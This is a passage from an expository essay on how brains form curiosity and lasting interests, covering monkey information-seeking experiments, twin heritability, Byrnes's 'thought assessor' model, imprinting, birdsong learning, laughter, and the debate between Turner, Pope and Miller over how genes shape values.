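The firmest knowledge is about particular drives. Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem monitor the body, and changes in their activity alter what an animal seeks. Neuroscientists have identified the cells and many of the molecules involved in hunger, and they have partial accounts of thirst, salt appetite and some social drives in mice. They agree that dopamine strongly affects learning and the pursuit of rewards, and that a reward's value depends on the animal's state.

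Researchers disagree about whether dopamine signals an error in predicted reward, an error in predictions of any kind or something about causes, and about whether the brain combines its drives into one number before it learns from them. A single number makes the mathematics easy, but the 20 kinds of dopamine neuron in a fly suggest a more complicated arrangement. Byrnes's division of the brain into two subsystems organises many of the facts, but it remains a hypothesis. Even the sympathetic essay in Asterisk describes it as "far from validated in its details" and argues that a proper test would need very large brain-mapping projects.

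Nobody can write out the reward function of any mammal. We don't have a complete list of what it responds to, a formula for how it weighs hunger against fear or company, or an account of how it registers something as abstract as a friend's good opinion. An engineer could at least work from a diagram of the main parts involved in hunger. But no circuit is known for an interest in birds, and there may be no reason to expect one, because no animal's genes could have specified birdwatching.

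## How brains produce curiosity and lasting interests

If nobody inherits a circuit for birdwatching, birdwatchers' brains must build the interest from something more general. The obvious candidate is curiosity, which is one of three things that the word "interest" covers and that psychologists study separately. Curiosity is a person's wish to find out something in particular, such as what is making a noise in the reeds, and it ends once they find out. The emotion of interest is the feeling of being absorbed in something, such as watching a heron fish, and may last a few minutes. A lasting interest continues for years, even when the person is thinking about something else.

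### From a question to a hobby

In 1994 the economist George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity comes from a gap between what people know and what they want to know. In this theory, as summarised by *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations*, a paper on curious machines, a little knowledge can increase curiosity by exposing new questions, and more knowledge gradually satisfies it, so curiosity peaks at a moderate level of uncertainty. Adults are most curious about trivia questions when they half know the answer. *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (2026) cites similar evidence that infants, older children and rhesus monkeys attend most to events that are neither too predictable nor too surprising.

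In *What Is Interesting?*, the psychologist Paul Silvia (2005) argues that people feel interest when they judge that something is new or complex and that they can understand it. In one of his experiments, people read a baffling modern poem, and some of them first got a hint about its meaning. The hint made readers more confident that they could understand the poem, and they found it more interesting. The need to feel able to understand something also explains why people, unlike some of the curious programs, soon tire of white noise.

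Suzanne Hidi and Ann Renninger's *The Four-Phase Model of Interest Development* (2006) describes how a passing interest can become a lasting one. When a kingfisher catches a girl's attention on a school trip, she has a triggered situational interest. If her teacher gives her binoculars and a list to fill in, her attention may hold all week, as a maintained situational interest. An emerging individual interest begins when she looks for birds without being told to and starts asking her own questions. Years later she may have a well-developed individual interest, knowing a lot about birds and caring enough to keep looking through a wet morning when she sees none. The interest can fade at any phase without support.

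This description comes mostly from research on education and doesn't identify a mechanism. Loewenstein's gap may be part of one. Someone who knows only the word "gull" has no question to ask about the brown bird on the pier, but once they learn that a herring gull takes about four years to grow its adult plumage, they can wonder how old this one is. Answering that question raises another. General curiosity and growing knowledge could therefore sustain an interest in birds without a circuit for birds, though they would do the same for an interest in moths or steam engines.

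### Monkeys that want to know

In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let monkeys choose between two coloured targets. One led to a symbol that revealed whether the coming drink of water would be large or small, and the other led to a symbol that gave no information about the drink. The choice did not affect how much the monkeys drank, but they came to prefer the informative target. Their dopamine cells responded to the prospect of information much as they did to the prospect of water.

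*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes a later version of the experiment with three targets, which led to an informative symbol always, half the time or never. The monkeys preferred the targets in that order. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded cells in the lateral habenula, a small structure that inhibits dopamine cells. The cells' response to the same informative symbol depended on how likely the monkey had been to get one. If information has a value of 2 and the monkey expects it half the time, the expected value is 1, so getting the information is worth 1 more than expected. The researchers called this difference an information prediction error and concluded that animals value information in itself.

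Savouring, which the paper's title mentions, could also explain the monkeys' choice. A monkey that knows a large drink is coming can enjoy the wait, and may choose the informative target for that enjoyment. Pigeons have even given up food for advance notice, choosing an option that gave food 20% of the time with a signal beforehand over one that gave food 50% of the time without a signal. This looks more like an attraction to good news than a useful desire for knowledge. *To know or not to know?* (2024), a review of such experiments, treats curiosity as only one interpretation of them.

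An experiment by Ilya Monosov's group at Washington University in St. Louis makes it less likely that savouring is the whole explanation. White, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2019), in *A neural network for information seeking*, showed monkeys a picture that signalled a 100%, 50% or 0% chance of juice three seconds later. After one second, a coloured cue appeared. After some pictures the colour revealed whether juice would come, and after others it was random, so the monkey found out only when the juice came or didn't. The monkey could not change the result.

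The team recorded 154 cells that distinguished uncertain rewards from certain ones. The cells were in the anterior cingulate cortex, towards the front of the brain, and in two parts of the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that help to select actions. In 65 of them, this signal before the cue depended on whether the cue would be informative. The monkeys' gaze followed a similar pattern. Just before an informative cue, they looked more at the 50% picture than at the one that guaranteed juice. If they had simply been anticipating the juice, they should have looked more at the picture that guaranteed it.

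White and colleagues then used an injected drug to temporarily silence cells in the basal ganglia on one side of the brain. Monkeys normally shift their gaze faster to a picture that will bring information. Over 17 sessions with the drug, this bias shrank for pictures on the side of the screen opposite the injection, but it did not shrink over 26 control sessions. The bias was unchanged for pictures on the same side as the injection, so the drug had not simply made the animals drowsy.

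Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues found that people and monkeys weigh information against ordinary rewards in very similar ways (Medical Xpress, 2024). The four monkeys in the study had to trade off information against juice. Cells in the lateral habenula signalled the combined value of the two and influenced the decision as the monkey made it.

Brains don't necessarily contain a single appetite for knowledge. Jezzini, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found that attitudes to news about rewards and to news about punishments are separable, both in behaviour and in the activity of cells (*A prefrontal network integrates preferences for advance information about uncertain rewards and punishments*). A general drive to reduce uncertainty would treat both kinds of news alike.

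### The zona incerta and new things

These monkeys all wanted information about their next drink, which is seldom what a birdwatcher is curious about. Experiments on novelty are more relevant to a birdwatcher's curiosity, and they suggest that the zona incerta, a thin region of cells beneath the thalamus, is involved.

Mice investigate, eat and hunt with many of the same movements, so it is hard to tell from those movements which one a mouse is motivated to do. Ahmadlou explains in *A brain circuit for curiosity* that his group dealt with this by letting mice choose freely between two objects. *A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior* (Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues, 2021) reports that inhibitory cells in the middle part of the zona incerta are essential for the decision to investigate an object or another mouse. The prelimbic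 cortex, at the front of the brain, sends these cells a signal to start exploring, and the mouse's level of motivation changes how strongly the cells respond. When the cells become more active, they inhibit the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain, and the mouse moves on to a closer investigation.

Monosov's group found a related role for the region in monkeys. Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2022), in *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, trained four monkeys with abstract patterns on a screen. When a monkey looked at certain familiar patterns, they were replaced by one it had never seen. When it looked at others, they were replaced by another familiar one. The monkey got the same juice reward either way. All four monkeys looked sooner at the patterns that led to something new, and the three given a choice between the two kinds preferred those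 patterns.

The researchers compared how many cells in three places responded differently to novelty, and how many responded differently to an unexpected reward than to a signal of no reward.

| Where the cells were | Cells recorded | Distinguished new from familiar | Distinguished reward from no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zona incerta | 103 | 24 | 20 |
| Lateral habenula | 158 | 16 | 87 |
| Substantia nigra (probable dopamine cells) | 32 | 2 | 16 |

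About 2 cells in 32 would pass the statistical test by chance, so these dopamine cells showed no sign of responding to novelty as a reward. When Ogasawara and colleagues silenced the zona incerta on one side in two monkeys, the preference for novelty shrank only on the opposite side of the screen. They also recorded from 17 other regions to find where the predictions of novelty came from. The best candidate was a part of the temporal lobe used to recognize and remember objects, where the signals appeared earlier than in the zona incerta.

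Ogasawara and colleagues partly credit people who build artificial learners with the idea that a brain might pursue novelty separately from reward. Here neuroscientists took a hypothesis from engineers, while the strong reading of the claim requires the understanding of brains to come first.

However, *Reduction in the activity of VTA/SNc dopaminergic neurons underlies aging-related decline in novelty seeking* (2023) ties the loss of novelty seeking in old mice to their dopamine cells. Artificially activating such cells also made mice spend longer in the exposed centre of an empty box, probably because they were less anxious. But this effect built up over the session, while exploration of new objects declined. Mice and monkeys may differ, or novelty may involve dopamine only when new things could turn out to be useful, which they never were in the monkeys' task.

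The zona incerta isn't dedicated to curiosity either. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* (2023) reviews experiments in which the hunger hormone ghrelin activated the region's inhibitory cells, and switching those cells on with light made mice binge eat. Other work links them to catching prey. *Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior* reports that such cells in mice signal that a movement is happening, whatever its direction, and that destroying or manipulating them had little effect on how well the animals did their tasks. The region has several parts with different connections, which may explain some of the disagreement between these findings. The monkey results are harder to explain by movement alone, because the animals made the same eye movements towards both kinds of pattern.

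### Trivia questions in the scanner

Researchers can rarely record single cells in people, so they use scanners that measure blood flow. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2009), in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, scanned 19 students as they read 40 trivia questions, guessed the answers and rated their curiosity. Questions that made them more curious produced more activity in the caudate, a part of the basal ganglia that also responds when people expect rewards. In further experiments, people would spend scarce tokens or extra time to get answers they were curious about, and they remembered such answers better a week or two later.

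Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath (2014), in *States of Curiosity Modulate Hippocampus-Dependent Learning via the Dopaminergic Circuit*, made people wait 14 seconds for the answer to each question and showed them an unrelated face during the wait. Participants later recalled about 71% of the answers they had been curious about and 54% of the others. They were also about four percentage points better at recognising faces they had seen while curious. The benefit for faces was larger in people whose midbrain and hippocampus, a region essential for new memories, were more active together while they were curious.

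Curiosity may also improve memory for whatever happens to be around, so that a birdwatcher looking for one warbler would learn about the whole wood. This result is less secure than the finding that curiosity improves memory for answers. *Age-Related Changes in Curiosity* (2025) found that curiosity helped both young and older adults to remember, but only what they had actively engaged with.

Curiosity can also work against the person who feels it. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (2026) gives the example of people who have just bought a house and keep checking the prices of others, though this may fill them with regret. The paper describes growing agreement that curiosity motivates people as food and money do. Being drawn to information that may bring regret resembles Berridge's wanting without liking.

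*Neural responses to state curiosity in young children* (2026) notes that decisions to satisfy curiosity and decisions to satisfy hunger both activate the nucleus accumbens. But a scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of cells, so the two motives could use different cells in the same region. *Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information* adds that in many experiments the more informative choice also brings more reward, so information and reward would look alike in a scan even if the brain computes them separately.

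### What twins can tell about interests

Individuals differ in curiosity even when their upbringing is the same. In *Uncertainty modulates visual maps during noninstrumental information demand*, two monkeys went through identical training, but uncertainty had a stronger effect on one and expected reward on the other. Two animals are too few to explain the difference, but thousands of human twins have answered questionnaires about the work and hobbies they like.

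Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If both kinds grow up in equally similar surroundings, the extra resemblance of identical twins reflects half the effect of genes. Researchers double it:

h² = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

Here r is the correlation between twins on some measure, such as liking outdoor work, and h² is heritability, the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences. If the correlations were 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins, heritability would be 0.4. Shared family environment would account for 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the remaining 0.5 would come from experiences the twins don't share and measurement error.

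Real estimates are close to this. In *Heritability of Interests*, Lykken, Bouchard and colleagues (1993) tested 924 pairs of twins raised together and 92 pairs raised apart, and attributed about half the variation in interests to genes. Betsworth, Bouchard and colleagues (1994) studied vocational interests using data from twins, adoptive families and biological families. They attributed 36% of the variation to genes, 9% to the shared family environment, and 55% to experiences that family members didn't share and measurement error.

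Heritability measures how much genes contribute to differences within a population, but not how they do so. A heritable interest in birds therefore need not come from genes for liking birds. Genes might give a child sharp distance vision, a good memory for shapes and a preference for being alone, which would make birdwatching easier and more pleasant for her than for other children. They might make her restless indoors, so that she sees more birds. In a city without birds or books about them, the heritability of birdwatching would fall to zero even if everyone's genes were the same as before.

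Heritability can also be low for the most firmly innate traits. Nearly everyone's genes specify ten fingers, and most people who have fewer lost them in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low. Similarly, a twin study could find no genetic influence on an innate drive that everyone had to the same degree.

If children mostly copied their parents' enthusiasms, the figure for shared families should be larger, because siblings raised together would end up much more alike than they do. The separate experiences that matter include friends, particular teachers and luck, but twin studies can't distinguish their effects.

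### Two routes to a love of wine

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes proposes how some of those experiences might work, using the example of an imaginary man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Byrnes's explanation relies on "Approval Reward", his term for an innate reward that people get from noticing that someone they like or admire feels good when thinking about them.

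On the "person-first" route, Bob's best friends or favourite celebrities think wine is wonderful. When he talks about wine, he notices that his friends are pleased with him, and his brain registers a reward. Later, just imagining their approval, or that of a celebrity he will never meet, is pleasant. In time he takes pride in being someone who knows about wine.

On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves the taste of wine. When he meets someone who talks about wine with passion, some of his excitement about wine spreads to that person, and he begins to admire them. Approval Reward then works as before, making Bob proud to be a connoisseur because he now admires people who would think well of one. Byrnes also suggests a more direct mechanism, a kind of cross-talk between Bob's thoughts about his own enjoyment and his thoughts about other people's. He used to explain this as a mistaken belief that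 others share one's tastes, but now doubts that it depends on a false belief. He says he is still unsure of the details, and regards the two routes as ends of a spectrum.

Several parts of this theory are uncertain. Nobody has located a circuit for Approval Reward, and Byrnes calls it putative. He says some of his colleagues favor a rival view, associated with the writers Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, that people mostly do whatever will raise their future prestige. Byrnes thinks prestige explains less than they suppose, because a person can be moved by how a cartoon character would judge him, even though the character can't raise his standing with anyone.

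Psychologists could test the theory's predictions. They could follow several hundred teenagers for some years and ask them every month what they enjoy and whom they admire. Admiration for a birdwatcher should come before enjoyment of birds on the person-first route and after it on the desire-first route. Universities that assign roommates at random provide a natural experiment, since students should take up a roommate's hobby more often if they admire the roommate. In a quick laboratory test of the desire-first route, researchers could give half the participants an absorbing introduction to birdsong and the other half a dull one, then ask everyone how admirable a stranger who records birdsong seems. If the absorbing lesson didn't make the stranger seem more admirable, that would be evidence against the desire-first route.

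Both routes, if real, start from something already in place. Bob needs either to admire friends who like wine or to enjoy the taste himself. Wine at least acts on innate taste and on the brain's response to alcohol, whereas seeing a distant wading bird has no such immediate effect. Byrnes's own urge to share what he has worked out is a closer example. He traces it to an innate dislike of feeling confused and a delight in understanding, which he thinks turned into pride by the desire-first route. A birder who loves identifying difficult gulls might have a similar history, but the same delight in understanding could have led to an interest in fungi instead.

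Gauthier, Skudlarski and colleagues (2000), in *Expertise for Cars and Birds Recruits Brain Areas Involved in Face Recognition*, found that a brain region best known for responding to faces responded more to birds in bird experts and more to cars in car experts. The response to birds is a mark of skill at telling them apart, which someone who catalogues birds for a museum might have without being interested in them. The finding doesn't explain why the experts wanted to learn.

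For curiosity in general, researchers can name the brain regions and cells involved, predict when they will be active, and weaken an animal's preference for information or novelty by silencing them. They can't yet state the rule a brain uses to decide how much a piece of information is worth. Their experiments also cover only seconds or minutes, as does related work on perseverance. *Persist or Quit?* (Mackenzie, 2025) describes a University College London study that found three types of midbrain cell whose activity determines whether a mouse sticks with a task, switches or gives up. Nobody has recorded a brain through the months in which a school trip turned into a passion. To explain why one person loves birds and her sister doesn't, researchers have only heritability figures, a four-phase description and untested theories.

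Most parents and teachers know no neuroscience, yet they often get others interested in something new, for example by taking them birdwatching. This is teaching, not direct programming, so it doesn't count against the strong or middle readings of the claim. It fits the weak reading, because a parent who takes two children birdwatching can't predict which of them will ask to go again.

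## How a built-in drive becomes attached to a learned concept

Both of Byrnes's routes to a love of wine start from an innate reward and end with a man who is proud to be a connoisseur. Genes can build a detector for sugar because the cells that taste sweetness form similarly in every baby and send signals to predictable places in the brainstem. But the concept of a connoisseur has to be learned, and it consists of a pattern of activity among brain cells that no gene could have specified in advance.

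The essay in Asterisk has a similar example, in which a scientist makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague and feels ashamed. Innate circuits probably supply much of the bad feeling, but they contain no representation of a colleague and no information about which cells will come to represent one. The essay calls the question of how a built-in drive becomes connected to a learned concept a version of the symbol grounding problem. That is the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the problem of how the symbols in a thinking system become connected to things in the world.

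In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a post last revised in March 2025, Byrnes argues that two obvious answers just restate the question. One is that the genome wires the right cells to the drive, which doesn't explain how it identifies those cells. The other is that the brain learns the connection, but learning needs a signal that marks right and wrong answers, and the source of that signal also needs explaining. Byrnes accepts that a sceptic could conclude that no solution exists, and that brains therefore can't learn their concepts from scratch.

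### What a genome cannot locate

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, used the problem to argue that genes can't directly specify many of the things people value. He began with an engineer who wants an AI to value trees but can't predict where a trained network will store its concept of a tree. The genome is in the same position, because it has to specify the brain's wiring before the brain has learned anything.

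1. People learn the concept of death, and it doesn't form in the same cells in everyone.
2. A circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death would need a connection to those cells.
3. The genome can't specify that connection in advance.
4. So the genome can't make people afraid of death by detecting the thought and triggering fear.

Turner applied the same reasoning to thoughts about one's family, gaining power, being cheated and other people's status. He made an exception for anything a circuit can detect directly from the senses. For example, genes could attach a detector for cute faces to the cells that carry signals out of the eye, because those cells are in predictable places. He concluded that genes supply fairly simple machinery, and that most human values develop as this machinery interacts with experience.

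A built-in circuit might still detect a learned concept if concepts form in predictable regions, even if not in predictable cells. Turner replied that the cortex develops very different functional areas in people born blind. A circuit connected to the usual region for the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they still care about others, so such a circuit can't be the main reason people care about each other. After a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, Turner put the chance that the genome has access to several such thoughts at about 8%, and later lowered it to 3%.

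To make the point, Byrnes imagines a programmer who has to edit the code that trains an image classifier so that the finished classifier is confused specifically about the shape of a Toyota Camry's tyres. The classifier starts from random settings and learns from pictures that the programmer doesn't control. Byrnes says no edit to the code would produce that confusion. He uses the comparison to argue against the theory that evolution made people ignorant of their own motives, such as their reasons for laughing.

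The comparison is convincing if the target has to be precise. A programmer who could accept a rougher target might add a few lines of code that detect dark rings under large shiny shapes and scramble the training whenever one appears. The classifier would then be bad at recognising tyres in general, and perhaps other round objects such as saucepans. Animals seem to solve their version of the problem with similarly rough detectors.

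### Crude detectors that direct early learning

A newly hatched gosling imprints on its mother: it learns her appearance during a short critical period and stays near her from then on. Byrnes gives the period as 13 to 16 hours after hatching. A gosling that sees no goose in that time may imprint on a person, a boot or a box.

1. The optic tectum, the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus, contains a simple innate detector that responds to anything roughly like a mother.
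2. During the critical period, each response trains a predictor in the part of the brain that learns. The training increases the predictor's output for whatever the gosling is seeing at the time.
3. When the period ends, the training stops for good.
4. The predictor's output runs to a fixed place among the innate circuits, which reward the gosling for being near whatever activates it, and for planning to get there.

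The genome builds the predictor and its output connection, and experience determines what activates the predictor, so the genome never has to locate the concept of this particular goose. The trained predictor can also be much more discriminating than the detector used to train it. Byrnes calls the sketch plausible but says he hasn't read enough about imprinting to know whether it is correct.

Experiments on chicks support part of Byrnes's sketch. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and their colleagues at Cambridge found that chicks raised in the dark tended to prefer a stuffed hen to a box, although they had never seen either. Damage to a small region of the forebrain impaired the chicks' ability to learn to recognise a particular object, but not this general preference. The general preference and the learned recognition therefore depend on different parts of the brain, as the sketch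 requires.

Human babies may have something similar. In the first hour after birth, they turn their heads and eyes further to follow a simple drawing of a face than one with the same features scrambled. Johnson and John Morton proposed in 1991 that a crude innate mechanism keeps faces in view while the cortex learns what faces look like. Other researchers have since suggested that newborns simply prefer patterns with more detail in the upper half, which would make the mechanism even cruder. It would still pick out faces in most nurseries, because few other things with that pattern come close to the baby.

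Crude detectors can also work in a chain. Asterisk describes a computer model that Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman published in 2012 to explain how infants might learn about hands and gaze. A hand is hard to recognise because it is small and constantly changes shape. The model starts from an innate cue for "movers", things that make other things move.

1. Something in motion reaches an object that was still, and the object moves. The model labels the moving thing as a hand.
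2. From many such examples it learns what hands look like, and can then recognise one that isn't moving anything.
3. An innate face detector finds the eyes. The model assumes that people tend to look towards hands, so the position of the hand shows roughly where the eyes are pointing. From this it learns to read the direction of gaze.
4. An infant that can follow a carer's gaze can attend to the same things, which helps it to imitate and to work out what other people know.

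The first step will produce some wrong labels, since a ball that knocks over a cup is also a mover. These mistakes do little harm as long as most movers in an infant's life are hands. The model shows that a motion cue is enough to start learning about where other people are looking, without any innate description of a hand, but it doesn't show that infants learn this way.

### Birdsong and a target stored in memory

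The right song for a young songbird depends on which adults it grew up with, so a crude detector couldn't determine whether the bird is singing well. The bird listens to a tutor, memorises the song, and practises thousands of times while its brain compares the result with the memory. According to Asterisk, dopamine cells in the bird's brain signal whether a note came out closer to the tutor's version or further from it.

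The genome can specify this comparison without any information about the song, just as a programmer can write code that checks whether two files match without knowing their contents. Suppose the stored phrase has three notes at 600, 700 and 650 hertz, and the bird sings 600, 760 and 650. The second note is off by 60 hertz, so the circuit can penalise whatever the bird did to produce it. A bird raised by a different tutor would remember different notes but could use the same circuit.

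In 2016 Jesse Goldberg's group at Cornell University tested the dopamine signal in zebra finches. The researchers played distorted sound over one syllable some of the times a bird sang it. The dopamine cells fired less after a distorted syllable, and more when the syllable could have been distorted but wasn't. Nobody gave the bird food or water as a reward, so this shows that the cells respond to how well a song went by the bird's own standard. The experiment doesn't show how the bird stores the tutor's song.

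Asterisk also reports that these error signals are strong when a bird practises alone and much weaker when it sings to a potential mate, so an innate rule seems to control when the bird applies the learned standard. A love of birds could conceivably work the same way, combining a general drive to match an admired model with a memory of what that model does.

### A thought assessor in numbers

Byrnes's general solution is the thought assessor, a learned circuit that predicts an innate reaction from the current thought. The predictor in the gosling is one example. He suggests that a brain may contain hundreds or thousands of these assessors, mainly in and around the striatum, each for a different reaction, such as crying, getting goosebumps or fleeing. An assessor receives signals from many cells in the learned world model. When the innate reaction occurs or fails to occur, the steering subsystem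 sends back a correction, and only the inputs that helped the prediction keep their influence.

Take a child whose innate circuits make her flinch when something hurts her skin. An assessor learns to predict the flinch, and three of its inputs are the child's learned patterns for a wasp, the garden and her grandmother. Each input is 1 when the pattern is active and 0 when it isn't. The assessor multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

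prediction = w₁ × wasp + w₂ × garden + w₃ × grandmother

After each occasion, the weight of every active input changes by half the error, which is the actual reaction minus the prediction. This is one of the simplest learning rules, and the brain may use a more complicated one. The weights start at 0, and the child is stung every time she meets a wasp.

| Occasion | What the child is aware of | Flinch | Prediction | Wasp weight afterwards | Garden weight | Grandmother weight |
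|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wasp, garden | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Garden, grandmother | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | Wasp, grandmother | 1 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 6 | The same three situations again | 1 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 9 | And again | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

After the first sting, the garden alarms the child as much as the wasp does. After nine occasions, almost all the weight is on the wasp. If somebody then tells her there is a wasp in her lemonade, the words activate the wasp pattern, the assessor predicts a flinch of 0.97, and the innate circuits can make her flinch even though nothing has touched her. The genome specified the flinch and an assessor to predict it, and the child learned to associate the flinch with wasps.

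The result is only as precise as the experience allows. If the child had met wasps only in the garden and had never been there without one, the weights for wasps and gardens would have stayed at 0.50 each, because together they would have predicted every sting correctly. She would then flinch weakly at a garden even with no wasp there.

An assessor's output can also affect which reaction the innate circuits produce. Byrnes illustrates this with small children's fear of strangers. He supposes that innate detectors recognise an adult from sight, sound and smell, and that the default reaction is fear. When a child first meets a man, her assessors predict nothing in particular, so she is scared, and the assessors learn to predict fear of him. If he stays and plays with her and nothing bad happens, the innate circuits eventually switch to calm, and the assessors learn to predict that instead.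 At the next meeting, their prediction of calm overrides the default. The child behaves as if she had an innate fear of strangers, though none of her innate circuits represents the concept of a stranger.

Byrnes also proposes that reactions to other people's feelings come from an overlap between thoughts about them and thoughts about ourselves. The thought "his stomach is getting punched" shares part of its pattern with "my stomach is getting punched". Suppose the thought about my stomach consists of ten signals, each with a weight of 0.1 in the assessor for cringing, and the thought about his includes four of them. Watching the punch then produces a cringe signal of 0.4. Byrnes calls such echoes "transient empathetic simulations". They would give innate circuits a sign that somebody else is feeling something, even though those circuits have no concept of somebody else. An envy circuit, for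 example, could give a negative reward whenever a person who isn't happy gets an echo of somebody else's happiness.

Byrnes admits that he is passing over some difficulties here, and the wasp example suggests one. Each time the child watches somebody else get punched and feels no blow herself, the assessor should learn from its error, so the echo ought to fade. The brain would need some way to protect the echo from correction. Byrnes thinks the remaining issues are solvable, partly because he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. That is a weak reason, since the right mechanism may be one nobody has thought of.

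### From tickling to jokes

Laughter is one of the best-developed examples of how an innate reaction could spread to abstract ideas. *Philosophy of Humor*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the theory that humour evolved from mock fighting in apes, with laughter as a signal of play. *Laughing, Tickling, and the Evolution of Speech and Self* traces human laughter to the laboured breathing of rough play, which can still be heard in a chimpanzee's panting laugh. Play signals are useful because a play fight can easily turn into a real one. Dogs signal play by bowing, and rats by chirping at about 50 kilohertz, too high for people to hear.

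In *A Theory of Laughter*, Byrnes proposes a rule that innate circuits could follow. An early version, which a reader quotes in the comments on *A Theory of Laughter*, has three conditions:

1. The hypothalamus and brainstem have some evidence of danger, of the kind that makes the heart beat faster.
2. At the same time, they have stronger evidence of safety.
3. They also have evidence of company.

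If all three conditions hold, the animal laughs, or does its species' equivalent, and feels livelier and safer. The circuits need no concept of a joke, because all their inputs are signals already in the innate part of the brain.

Tickling fits this account because a touch on the throat or ribs, which are vulnerable in a fight, triggers a startle reaction, while the presence of a trusted person is evidence of safety. People can't tickle themselves because their own touch doesn't startle them. If the tickling becomes too intense, the signs of danger outweigh the signs of safety, and the person pushes the hand away. Byrnes considers it obvious that tickling is part of play fighting, but according to a Gresham College lecture, the reason for ticklishness remains unclear.

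Thought assessors could make the same rule apply to conversation as well as tickling. Suppose adults have scolded a boy several times for using rude words. An assessor that predicts alarm now responds to his learned pattern for rudeness. When a friend says something rude at a sleepover, that assessor produces a mild alarm, others predict safety because the adults are asleep, and the boy laughs. As he grows up, embarrassment, confusion and threats to his status can cause the mild alarm that a hand on the ribs causes in tickling.

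The theory also explains why jokes become less funny with repetition. An assessor learns from false alarms, and under the rule in the wasp example, a false alarm of 0.4 would fall to 0.2 after one hearing and 0.1 after two. Byrnes compares this with a horror film that gets less frightening with each viewing.

Everyday conversation fits the theory quite well. The psychologist Robert Provine had assistants record what people in public places said just before somebody laughed. The assistants judged only 10 to 20% of the remarks to be even remotely humorous. Typical remarks included "I'll see you guys later" and "Can I join you?" These carry a little social tension among people who are basically safe with each other.

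Jokes are harder to account for. One reader suggested that puns depend on surprise, not danger, and Byrnes answered that surprise is itself a common source of arousal. Another argued that humour generally involves playing with different ways of seeing something, and offered a comic with no obvious danger in it as a possible counterexample. Byrnes replied that a change of viewpoint isn't enough. For example, a storyteller who interrupts Goldilocks to say that the story will take four minutes changes the listener's viewpoint without making anyone laugh. But he incorporated part of the objection, suggesting that one thought may be unable to produce both alarm and safety, so a joke would need an alarming view of something and a safe one in quick succession.

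A third reader described stepping in front of a car that stopped just in time, which involves surprise, arousal and relief but isn't funny. Byrnes answered that the person's body would stay on edge long after the danger had passed, so the two signals wouldn't overlap. He conceded that readers could fairly accuse him of special pleading, because he can't specify the signals in detail and can always adjust them to fit.

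Only experiments on the circuit could settle this. Asterisk says researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats, but Byrnes says he can't identify the cells in his theory and thinks nobody has studied them. Michael Brecht's group in Berlin reported in 2023 that cells in the periaqueductal gray respond to both play and tickling, and that rats play less when this area is blocked. This shows that the area is involved in play, but not that any cells there weigh danger against safety.

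### Geoffrey Miller's objections

Turner and his colleague Quintin Pope used the argument about the genome as part of "shard theory", an account of how human values develop. In a long critique of the theory, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that the same argument would rule out hearts and spines. A genome has no access to a finished heart or spine either, but it builds both, because genes that produce better hearts leave more copies of themselves. Miller saw no reason why it couldn't build a fear of death in the same way, and called the contrary view an argument from failure of imagination.

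Pope replied that the argument was about a constraint on how a fixed circuit can interact with a learned world model. Neither a heart nor the blink reflex, which is present at birth, has to find anything in such a model. Babies aren't born afraid of death in the abstract, and another commenter thought the desire for dollar bills was an even clearer case. Whatever recipe the genome has for producing that desire must work through learning. This seems a good answer to the comparison with organs, though it leaves open how specific such a recipe can be.

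Miller also argued from behaviour genetics that if genes only set up some simple reward circuits before birth and experience does the rest, the heritability of psychological traits should fall as people grow up. For many traits, it rises. Byrnes finds this unsurprising, because people with similar innate rewards will tend to choose similar lives once they have had time to explore. For example, a girl whose genes make quiet and open air unusually rewarding may spend her weekends wherever her parents take her when she is six, but can choose to spend them on a marsh when she is thirty.

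The twin studies of interests therefore can't show which side is right. Their estimates are close to Pope's rough guess that genes explain about half of the variation in human traits, and both sides can accept such a figure because it doesn't show how the genes have their effect.

Miller also pointed to genetic influences on the structure of the whole brain, including the cortex. Byrnes agrees that the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly or entirely innate. Similarly, an engineer decides how many layers an image-recognition network has and which layers connect, but the network still has to learn everything it recognises. The more basic dispute is whether the cortex starts without useful content. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* lists the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who think it does, and Steven Pinker and most other evolutionary psychologists among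 those who would disagree. If the cortex has innate modules for tasks such as detecting cheats, locating concepts is a smaller problem, but it remains for recent concepts such as a colleague.

Miller and Turner disagreed partly because they used words differently. Miller said that jumping spiders' extra eyes, which detect predators approaching from behind, hardcode a fear of death in a functional sense. Turner agreed that evolution had made people likely to be afraid when death is near. He denied only that it could install a circuit that fires exactly when a person thinks about death. He doubted that anyone could tell from the behaviour alone whether evolution could select for such a thought directly. That seems right, but then the behaviour doesn't support his side either.

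### Direct and roundabout access

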